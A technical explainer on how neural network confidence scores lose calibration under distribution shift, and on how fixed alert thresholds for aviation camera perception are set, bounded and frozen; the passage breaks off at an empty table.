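# How neural network confidence loses calibration under distribution shift, and what this means for fixed alert thresholds in aviation perception

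## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model reports match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. A neural network that classifies images attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each output, and engineers often set a fixed threshold on it, such as warning the crew when confidence is 0.9 or more. The threshold depends on outputs with a given confidence being correct at the same rate in service as in development, and that rate can change when the images in service differ from those the developers had.

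As an example, a network might classify each frame from an airliner's nose camera on final approach as runway, other traffic, or neither. A real system would also locate the runway in the frame, but a class label is enough to define the terms. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides a public dataset for the runway part of this task, built mostly from Google Earth imagery. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, covering the last three nautical miles of the approach. The main task assumes a fully visible runway, clear daylight and no clouds or rain, so a threshold set on images like these is set for fine weather.

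### From raw outputs to a confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose that for one frame the logits are 3 for runway, 1 for traffic and 0 for neither. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are $e^3 \approx 20.09$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, which sum to about 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The confidence is the largest of these, 0.84.

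This arithmetic makes no reference to how often the network is right. Double all three logits and the class order stays the same, but the confidence jumps to 0.98. Either figure might match the network's real accuracy on such frames, or neither might. (Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the logits by one fitted number.)

Training determines how large the logits become. The usual loss, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a low probability for the correct class, and with unlimited data it would be lowest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. But training sets are finite, and a large network can classify nearly all of its training images correctly. After that, it can lower the loss further by becoming more confident, and the inflated confidence carries over to new images, on which it is less accurate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and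 colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its likelihood loss on them rose. A much older five-layer design was less accurate on the same photographs but well calibrated. Greater depth and width were associated with worse calibration in the experiments, but the paper does not claim to have shown a cause.

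That result does not hold for every modern network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found several newer families of networks that are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) concludes from that work that a model's structure matters more than its size. Developers therefore have to measure a network's calibration, because its age and size are poor guides to it.

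### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the class the network picks, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A calibrated network correctly classifies 80% of the frames to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. The probability $P$ in the definition is over a population of frames and labels, so calibration is a property of a network together with a population. A claim that a network is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies that population.

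The reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. An analyst sorts the outputs into bins of similar confidence, then plots each bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, on the vertical axis. A calibrated network's points lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The plain diagram does not show how many frames each bin holds.

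Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of frames in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of frames. An invented test on 1,000 approach frames might look like this:

| Confidence | Frames | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
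|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| above 0.9 | 700 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.047. The 700 easy frames keep this average low, even though the network is 15 points overconfident at 0.8, where a designer might set the alert threshold. Lane suggests that the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap (0.15 here), may suit safety-critical uses better, but warns that on small test sets it depends heavily on where the bin edges fall.

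ECE has other weaknesses, and a couple of those on Lane's list hurt in aviation. For one and the same model the value shrinks as the test set grows, so figures from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare. It also works in absolute differences. If a network gives traffic a probability of 0.001 and traffic is there in 0.01 of such frames, the contribution to ECE is a negligible 0.009, although the network has understated the hazard tenfold. (Object detectors, which output boxes as well as classes, need a modified ECE.)

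ECE also discards the direction of the error. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) recommend looking at the calibration slope, which does show direction. The slope is the factor that converts reported log-odds into true log-odds. A slope below 1 means that the reported probabilities are too close to 0 and 1.

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the reported probabilities and what turned out to be true:

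$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the probability for class $k$ on frame $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The earlier frame with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 contributes 0.013 if it shows a runway and 0.50 if it shows traffic. Doubling the logits changes these contributions to 0.0002 and 0.64, so the extra confidence lowers the contribution by about 0.01 when the network is right and raises it by 0.14 when it is wrong.

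*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for using the Brier score alongside expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score needs no bins, uses the probabilities of all classes rather than only the top one, and is proper, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. However, it mixes accuracy with calibration, so a network can improve its score by classifying more frames correctly even as its calibration worsens.

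All of this assumes that each image has one correct label. Human annotators could disagree about a faint runway in haze, and it is then unclear what the network's confidence should match. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared networks calibrated to majority labels with the same networks calibrated to the full spread of human answers. The difference in Brier score averaged 0.079 for language tasks but only 0.003 for small photographs. Annotator disagreement therefore seems to be a minor problem, at least for clear images.

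### Calibrated and useless

Suppose half of all frames show a runway. A network that reports 0.5 for every frame is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but it is useless because any threshold selects either every frame or none. Suppose a second network reports 0.8 on half of the frames and 0.2 on the other half, and a runway appears in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its ECE is also zero, but a threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 separates the frames that probably show a runway from those that probably don't.

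The Brier score distinguishes the two networks, at 0.25 for the constant one and 0.16 for the other. Statisticians split the score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, which is zero for both networks. Uncertainty reflects how unpredictable the labels are before anyone looks at a frame, and is 0.25 for both. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate frames with different outcomes, and it accounts for the whole difference of 0.09. Lane, who gives this example, cautions that the split works only when many frames share the same reported probability. Softmax outputs almost never repeat, so in practice an analyst who wants the three terms still has to group scores.

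The same problem arises for networks that estimate a position instead of a class. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) compute an aircraft's position from the runway corners in a camera image. They point out that a calibrated estimate may still be too uncertain to be useful, so they measure sharpness, the narrowness of the estimates, alongside calibration.

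The constant network lacks discrimination, the ability of the scores to separate hazard from no hazard. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), also called the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes it as the share of pairs, each with one case that had the outcome and one that did not, in which the model gave the higher probability to the case that had it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If traffic appears in 2% of frames and the network reports 0.02 every time, its calibration is perfect but its AUC is 0.5. The alert then sounds on every frame if the threshold is below 0.02 and on none if it is above.

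The opposite failure, in which confidence changes but the ranking of frames does not, is easier to overlook because the AUC stays the same. In a yes-or-no task, for example, doubling every logit squares the odds. A frame scored at 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, that frame now triggers an alert when it did not before.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a real case from medicine, in which two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk were validated on two million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the first model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and the second selected 206. The second model had the slightly better AUC but overestimated risk. A team that compared them on AUC alone would have picked the second model and, at this threshold, treated almost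 twice as many men as with the first.

### What can change after development

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P_{\text{old}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(X,Y)$. Here $X$ is the camera frame and $Y$ its correct label. The effect on a fixed threshold depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

Fog, dusk or a replacement lens changes how the frames look but not what counts as a runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which also uses runway detection as its test case, calls this covariate shift. It can spoil calibration even if the network treats each frame exactly as before. Suppose that among frames with a confidence of 0.8, the network is right on 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the hazy ones. If a quarter of these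 frames in the development data are hazy, the network is right on 80% overall, and the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration at that confidence. In a winter when half of them are hazy, it is right on only 70%. Fog thicker than any in the development data adds a further problem, because the network has to extrapolate. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison in which calibration on validation data did not guarantee calibration on shifted data.

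Shifted scores are the most direct threat to a fixed threshold. Scores for frames with traffic may fall below the threshold, raising the miss rate, or scores for harmless frames may rise above it, raising the false alert rate. If discrimination also drops, there may be no other threshold that restores the old performance.

In prior probability shift, called prevalence shift in medicine, hazards such as traffic look the same as before but occur more or less often. Developers cause this shift when they include extra hazards in a dataset so that the network has enough examples. If half of the development frames contain traffic but only 1% of the frames in service do, then by Bayes' theorem the odds of traffic shrink by a factor of 99, the ratio of the prior odds. A confidence of 0.9, calibrated on the development data, means odds of 9 to 1. In service those odds become 1 to 11, a probability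 of about 0.08.

When frames that warrant an alert become rarer but each class looks the same, the miss rate and false alert rate at the old threshold don't change, because each is measured on one class only. But the share of alerts that are genuine falls sharply, so the argument for that threshold no longer holds. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested such shifts on 30 medical image tasks, increasing the class imbalance up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance and cut-offs tuned on development data stopped being optimal, while AUC held steady.

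These cases can overlap. If traffic becomes rarer, the mix of frames changes too, so the same event can satisfy both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the ambiguity by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which the frames within a class have changed. This distinction is useful for fixed alert thresholds because only a change within a class can alter the miss rate or the false alert rate. Both kinds of change often occur together. In four of the eight datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, class frequencies shifted along with the images or the population.

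A network may also receive kinds of input that were absent from its training data. If every example of "traffic" in that data was an aeroplane, a drone over the runway belongs to none of the network's classes, but softmax must still distribute a total of 1 among runway, traffic and neither. Ovadia and colleagues gave letters to networks trained only on handwritten digits, and most of the methods they tested returned high confidence. Calibration is undefined for such inputs because no available answer is correct. A threshold protects against them only if their scores happen to fall on the safe side of it, which ordinary training does not ensure.

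The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which designers intend a machine-learning component to work, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. Dario and colleagues distinguish three groups of frames: those outside this domain, those inside it that differ from the training data, and those on which the particular model fails. The third group can include any kind of frame, because a model may cope with unfamiliar frames and fail on familiar ones. If a manufacturer's stated domain includes light fog and its development images resemble the clear-daylight LARD set, a foggy approach is inside the domain and would pass a check on operating conditions. The threshold then applies to scores that nobody has compared with outcomes in fog.

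## How an alert threshold is set during development

A development team sets an alert threshold in six steps. It defines the event that should trigger an alert, holds out data, corrects the scores, chooses the threshold, bounds its error rates and freezes the result. Before starting, the team must decide whether the threshold will apply to a hazard's score or to the network's confidence in its own output, because changed conditions affect the two differently.

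### Alerting on a hazard or on doubt

A hazard-score alert sounds when the network's score for a hazard reaches a threshold, such as a 0.1 probability of traffic on the approach. A low-confidence alert sounds when the network's confidence in its own output falls below a threshold, such as 0.9 for a landing aid, and signals that the crew should take over.

If haze lowers every score, the hazard-score alert sounds less often and misses aircraft that it would have caught on a clear day. The low-confidence alert sounds more often, which is a nuisance but the safer kind of error. If haze instead makes the network wrong without lowering its confidence, the low-confidence alert does not sound, and the crew rely on a bad output. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports this failure in a language model. On an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar kinds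 of question, a single softmax threshold withheld too few answers on the unfamiliar half. To keep 80% of its answers correct, the model could answer only 48% of the questions. A separate error predictor, trained partly on other unfamiliar questions, raised that to 56%.

Researchers study low-confidence alerts under the name selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure such a system by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. With $t$ for the threshold and the other symbols as in the definition of calibration, these are

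$$\phi(t) = P(\hat{P} \ge t), \qquad R(t) = P(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid \hat{P} \ge t).$$

The invented test of 1,000 approach frames from the discussion of calibration error gives these values:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors with no alert | Correct frames with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 15.5% | 155 of 155 | 0 of 845 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 11.7% | 105 of 155 | 50 of 845 |
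| 0.9 | 70% | 5.0% | 35 of 155 | 180 of 845 |

The system should raise an alert when the network makes an error. At a threshold of 0.9, it misses 35 of 155 errors, a miss rate of 23%. The miss rate is easy to confuse with the selective risk, which is 5%.

### Defining the event and holding out data

A hazard-score alert concerns an event in the world, and a single frame is rarely the right unit for measuring it. In the 2021 *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, which AIcrowd ran with Amazon Prime Air, the organisers note that a system must determine whether an encounter calls for an avoidance manoeuvre, as well as detect the aircraft. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022), which describes a camera system for detecting aircraft from drones, therefore reports the share of encounters detected as well as false positives per image. The system aims to meet ASTM F3442, an industry standard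 for small drones that requires a probability above 95% of tracking an intruder at a given range.

The event also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the network's output. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines a situation as unsafe if a true safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car, will fall below a set limit unless someone acts. The warning system has only a prediction of that score. Because the definition uses the true score, the team can count a miss whenever that score falls below the limit and no alert has sounded.

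An alert may depend on settings besides the score threshold, and these have to be fixed along with it. James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, labelled a pixel as aircraft at a score of 0.999, and declared a detection only after an aircraft had appeared in $W$ frames in a row. On ten head-on encounters, $W = 16$ gave 48 false alarms an hour and $W = 31$ gave none. Their camera took about 15 frames a second, so $W = 31$ requires an aircraft to appear in every frame for about two seconds.

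The value of 31 also shows why a team should test a threshold on held-out data. James and colleagues picked the smallest $W$ that gave no false alarms on the same ten encounters for which they reported the result. When they did the same for three other sets of encounters, the values were 15, 19 and 22. The absence of false alarms is therefore partly a result of how they chose $W$, and new flights could well produce some. Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid this by splitting their held-out images in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. If the scores need correcting, that step should also have its own data. Aviation video has to be split by flight, because neighbouring frames of one approach are nearly identical.

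### Correcting the scores

The team next corrects the scores so that they can be read as probabilities, often by temperature scaling. How much this matters depends on how the team will choose the threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves selective prediction unchanged at any given coverage. The system still accepts the same inputs, and only the threshold's numerical value changes.

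Temperature scaling can change how frames rank by confidence when there are three or more classes. For example, a frame with logits of 4, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 0.88, and one with logits of 4, 1 and 1 has a confidence of 0.91. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes these confidences to 0.73 and 0.69, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot report that such reordering brings at most small gains. It is still a reason to correct the scores before choosing the threshold, because a threshold chosen on uncorrected scores may select different frames after correction.

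### The cost rule

One way to choose the threshold is to compare the expected costs of alerting and staying silent. Let $p$ be the probability of a hazard given the score, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed hazard and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alert. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. Silence then has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and an alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. An alert is at least as cheap when

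$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \le p\,C_{\text{miss}}.$$

Moving the terms in $p$ to one side gives $C_{\text{false}} \le p\,(C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}})$, so the rule is to alert when

$$p \ge \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is considered nine times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. At that probability, silence and an alert have the same expected loss, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At 0.3, the expected loss is 2.7 for silence and 0.7 for an alert. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the team does not need to put a price on a collision, but it must decide how many false alerts it would accept to prevent one.

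Ghosh and colleagues compared their system with two others at a confidence threshold of 0.5. That is a reasonable common setting for a comparison, but under the cost rule it would suit an alert only if a miss and a false alert were equally harmful.

A version of this rule applies to low-confidence alerts. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives the form that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty $\varepsilon$, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error, whether or not the network would have been right. The system should abstain when the probability of error exceeds $\varepsilon$, that is, when confidence is below $1 - \varepsilon$. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for handing control to the crew, the confidence threshold is 0.9.

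Both versions need calibrated probabilities in service, and Liang and colleagues note that the true probabilities are hard to obtain in practice. Suppose traffic is present in 20% of the frames that a network scores at 0.05. With misses weighted nine to one against false alerts, the expected loss per frame is 1.8 without an alert and 0.8 with one, yet the rule produces no alert because 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.1. Errors far from the threshold don't change the decision in this way. A frame scored at 0.6 that should have been 0.9 triggers the alert either way, so the team should check calibration near the threshold.

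The rule can also fail when the hazard becomes more or less common. After the prevalence shift in the earlier example, a score of 0.9 meant a probability of about 0.08, so even a frame with that score would fall below the 0.1 needed to justify an alert here.

### The operating-point rule

Developers often find it hard to agree on how much weight to give each outcome, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give disengaging an autopilot as an example. The alternative is to set a limit on misses or false alerts and find the threshold that meets it on held-out data.

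Suppose a team has 200 held-out encounters with traffic, records the highest traffic score in each and allows a miss rate of 5%. It sorts the 200 scores and sets the threshold at the eleventh lowest, so the ten encounters below it are the permitted 5% of misses. The team then measures the false alert rate at this threshold on held-out flights without traffic. If that rate is too high, no other threshold will meet both limits, because raising the threshold to reduce false alerts adds misses. Luo and colleagues attribute this conflict to the overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe cases, which more held-out data cannot remove. The team would need a network that better separates the two.

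Developers can also start from a false alert budget and set the threshold to meet it. In its 2021 contest, AIcrowd did not rank entries with more than 0.5 false alarms an hour. At the dataset's ten frames a second, that is one false alarm in 72,000 frames if each lasts a single frame, so a per-frame error rate that looks tiny may still be far too high. The *aot challenge extended abstract template*, a sample write-up for contestants, describes adjusting the detection threshold until the false alarm rate reaches the maximum allowed. The top entry on AIcrowd's final leaderboard detected 95% of encounters with 0.30 false alarms an hour.

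For low-confidence alerts, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two such budgets. A team can maximize coverage under a cap on selective risk, or minimize selective risk while meeting a minimum coverage. To cover 70% of inputs, the team sets the threshold at the 30th percentile of confidence on held-out data. In the invented test, that threshold is 0.9, because 300 of the 1,000 frames have lower confidence.

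The operating-point rule works even if the scores are uncalibrated. If every score were inflated in the same order-preserving way, the eleventh lowest would still separate the same encounters. The rule does require the joint distribution of scores and outcomes in service to match the held-out data. A miss budget alone requires only that the distribution of hazard scores stay the same, whereas selective risk and false alarms per hour also depend on the mix of scenes. If haze lowers the scores of real traffic, the eleventh-lowest score from clear days no longer marks the lowest 5%, so any of these budgets could be exceeded.

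### How far the error rate could be off

A threshold that misses 5% of 200 held-out encounters may miss more or fewer of the next 200, even in identical conditions. Luo and colleagues allow for this by setting the threshold with conformal prediction, a method based on ranks. Suppose a team has 30 unsafe examples and alerts whenever a new case looks at least as dangerous as the mildest of them. If the next unsafe case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking. The system misses it only if it ranks as milder than all 30 examples, a chance of 1 in 31, or 3.2%. Their formula requires at least 20 unsafe examples to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and they advise using about 30 to keep false alerts down. In tests on recorded driving data, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee, and false alerts were below 1% in many set-ups.

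The 3.2% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 30 examples the team might have drawn. One set in twenty would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 9.5%. Luo and colleagues add that misses can be correlated. They think this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could see several failures together. An airline is more like the company than the driver in this respect.

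To bound the miss rate of one particular threshold, the team needs fresh test cases and a confidence limit. The Clopper-Pearson limit is the usual exact choice. If a test on $n$ independent hazards produces $k$ misses, the one-sided upper limit $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer misses if the true miss rate is $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a true rate above $b$ would produce $k$ or fewer misses less than 5% of the time. Four misses in 200 encounters, an observed rate of 2%, give a limit of $b = 4.5\%$, and six give 5.8%. To demonstrate a miss rate below 5% on 200 encounters, the system can therefore miss at most four. A team that picked its threshold in the previous step to miss exactly 5% will probably fail, so it should aim well below the budget from the start.

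Geifman and El-Yaniv use the same equation and point out that simpler formulas give looser limits. For 30 hazards with no misses, the exact upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 22%.

The limit also assumes the team tests only one threshold. If the team tries several on the same data and keeps whichever passes, a threshold is more likely to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv handle this by dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds their search tries, about 13 for 5,000 images. On a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, they required a selective risk of at most 2% with 99.9% certainty. The chosen threshold covered 85% of the separate test images, with an error rate of 1.5% on those it covered.

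This arithmetic covers only sampling error. The equation assumes that all $n$ hazards have the same miss rate $b$, and the limit applies to future hazards only if they come from the same population. Suppose the 200 test encounters all took place in clear air, where the true miss rate is 2%, while in haze it is 20%. If 30% of encounters in service are hazy, the overall miss rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, well above the 4.5% limit. Testing 20,000 clear-air encounters instead, with 400 misses, would tighten the limit for clear air to about 2.2%, but the rate in service would still be 7.4%. Rabanser and Papernot separate sampling error from error due to distribution shift in their analysis of selective prediction, where the sampling term shrinks with the square root of the test size and the shift term does not depend on test size.

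### Freezing the threshold

Once the limit falls within the budget, the team freezes the threshold and everything that affects the scores: the network's weights, the temperature, the image processing, and any rule about consecutive frames. If any of these later changes, the team has to choose an operating-point threshold again, because it depends on the old scores. A cost threshold of 0.1 remains right after a network update if the team recalibrates the new scores and the costs have not changed.

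Liang and colleagues say that, like most existing work on selective prediction, they leave open how to build the held-out set and select the threshold. They compare methods by plotting risk against coverage at every threshold on the test data. The curve shows what a team could achieve by picking the best threshold for the shifted data, but an aircraft flies with a threshold the team chose beforehand.

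## Why softmax scores and temperature scaling fail on changed inputs

Ordinary training often leaves a network with logits that are too large. Temperature scaling shrinks them by dividing them all by a single number fitted on validation images. The right number depends on how strongly hazards stand out and how noisy the images are, so the fitted value can be wrong if either changes.

### Why training pushes the logits apart

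For each training frame the log loss, another name for the negative log-likelihood, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The runway frame with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gives derivatives of about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so a training step pushes the runway logit up and the other two down. The push weakens as $p$ approaches 1 but never stops, because softmax cannot produce exactly 1 from finite logits. A faint runway in haze gets the same label of 1 as a sharp one, so the push is towards full certainty on both.

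Training therefore keeps pushing the logits to grow after the network classifies its training frames correctly. Doubling the logits of the runway frame, for instance, lowers its loss from 0.17 to 0.02. If a new frame has the same logits but shows traffic, doubling them raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02, but by this stage the training set contains almost no such errors to limit the logits' growth.

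*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out the limiting case of a linear classifier trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights grow without limit while their direction slowly settles on the boundary with the widest margin. This slow change in direction can improve accuracy even while the validation loss is rising, which gives developers a reason to keep training. The proof covers deep networks only in a restricted setting.

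Experiments on full networks show a similar pattern. Xie, Tang and colleagues (*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, 2026) trained a 50-layer network on small photographs in ten classes for 200 passes through the data. Its ECE was lowest at about pass 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. By the end of training, images the network had been unsure about at pass 60 had nearly the same average confidence as the easy ones. A low-confidence alert relies on those images keeping lower scores.

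Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits their growth. Guo and colleagues found that increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so a team that tunes for accuracy alone will probably choose too little for good calibration.

Some recent networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The paper suggests extensive pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes but does not test them separately.

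### Confidence far from the training data

Inflated logits are a problem even on familiar images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result about very unfamiliar inputs for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

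Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + c_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $c_k$ are fixed for that region. The gap between the largest logit and the next grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence tends to 1. If the gap in a two-class network is $2\alpha$, the confidence is 0.88 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.98 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 5$. The only condition is that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network.

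Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 only means that $\alpha$ has to be twice as large to produce the same gap. Hein and colleagues add that an option to reject doubtful inputs doesn't help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high. A low-confidence alert is one such option, so it has the same problem.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. Haze also moves pixels towards a uniform grey instead of towards extreme values, so the theorem does not imply that fog must raise a network's confidence. It does show that nothing in a ReLU network's design forces confidence down as inputs become less familiar. Confidence does fall in some other designs, such as radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples. Their probabilities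 approach an even split far from the data.

### The temperature scaling algorithm

Temperature scaling acts on a finished network:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run it on labelled validation images that played no part in training, and store the logits $z_{ik}$ for each image $i$ and class $k$.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that minimises the average log loss after dividing the logits by $T$:

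$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{e^{z_{i y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}}$$

4. In service, divide every set of logits by $\hat{T}$ before applying softmax.

Here $y_i$ is the correct class of image $i$. Suppose a two-class network reports a confidence of 0.98 on each of 100 validation frames and is right on 90 of them. The loss is lowest when the scaled confidence is 0.9. In log-odds, 0.98 is 3.89 and 0.9 is 2.20, so $\hat{T}$ = 3.89/2.20 = 1.77.

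The temperature $T$ is easy to fit. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the validation loss is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one validation image wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit drives every confidence to 1. This is a danger for a runway classifier validated on a few hundred clear-daylight frames, because it could quite possibly classify them all correctly. The paper suggests restricting $T$ to values of at least 1, so that scaling can never increase the network's confidence.

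For a two-class hazard score, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of inputs. The score is $\sigma(z/T)$, where $z$ is the hazard logit minus the other logit and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If one frame has a larger $z$ than another, it also has a larger $z/T$ for every positive $T$. The AUC therefore stays the same, and with $T = 1.77$, a threshold of 0.78 on the scaled score flags the same frames as a threshold of 0.9 on the original score. If a network gives hazy traffic and empty sky the same scores, no temperature will separate them.

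With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how predictions rank by confidence, but it cannot change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction that is linear in the logits always preserves the predicted class. A team that wants a more flexible correction has to use a nonlinear one or accept that some predicted classes may change.

### Why one temperature stops being right

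Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. A model with a single feature illustrates what happens when service data come from a different one.

Suppose the network reduces each frame to one number $x$, such as the contrast of a dark shape against the sky. In the development data, $x$ is normally distributed with mean $+m$ in frames with traffic and $-m$ in frames without, and its variance is 1 in both. The two kinds of frame are equally common. By Bayes' theorem the log-odds of traffic are

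$$z = \ln\frac{e^{-(x-m)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+m)^2/2}} = \frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2} = 2mx.$$

A network that reports $2mx$ is perfectly calibrated, and the best temperature is 1. Now let a shift multiply both means by $a$ and the standard deviation by $b$. The frozen network still reports $z = 2mx$, but the true log-odds are

$$\frac{(x+am)^2-(x-am)^2}{2b^2} = \frac{2amx}{b^2} = \frac{a}{b^2}\,z.$$

The factor $a/b^2$ is the calibration slope, and the best temperature in the new conditions is its inverse, $b^2/a$. Mattei and Loureiro trace the use of this slope to test calibration to a 1958 paper by D. R. Cox.

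A reported probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the true odds are the reported odds raised to the power of the slope. If haze halves the contrast, the slope is 0.5 and the true odds are $9^{0.5} = 3$, a probability of 0.75. If the noise is 1.5 times as large, the slope is 1/2.25 = 0.44 and the true probability is 0.73. The table gives these and other cases, with the AUC for $m = 1$.

| Change | $a$ | $b$ | Slope | Best $T$ | True probability at a reported 0.9 | AUC |
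|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
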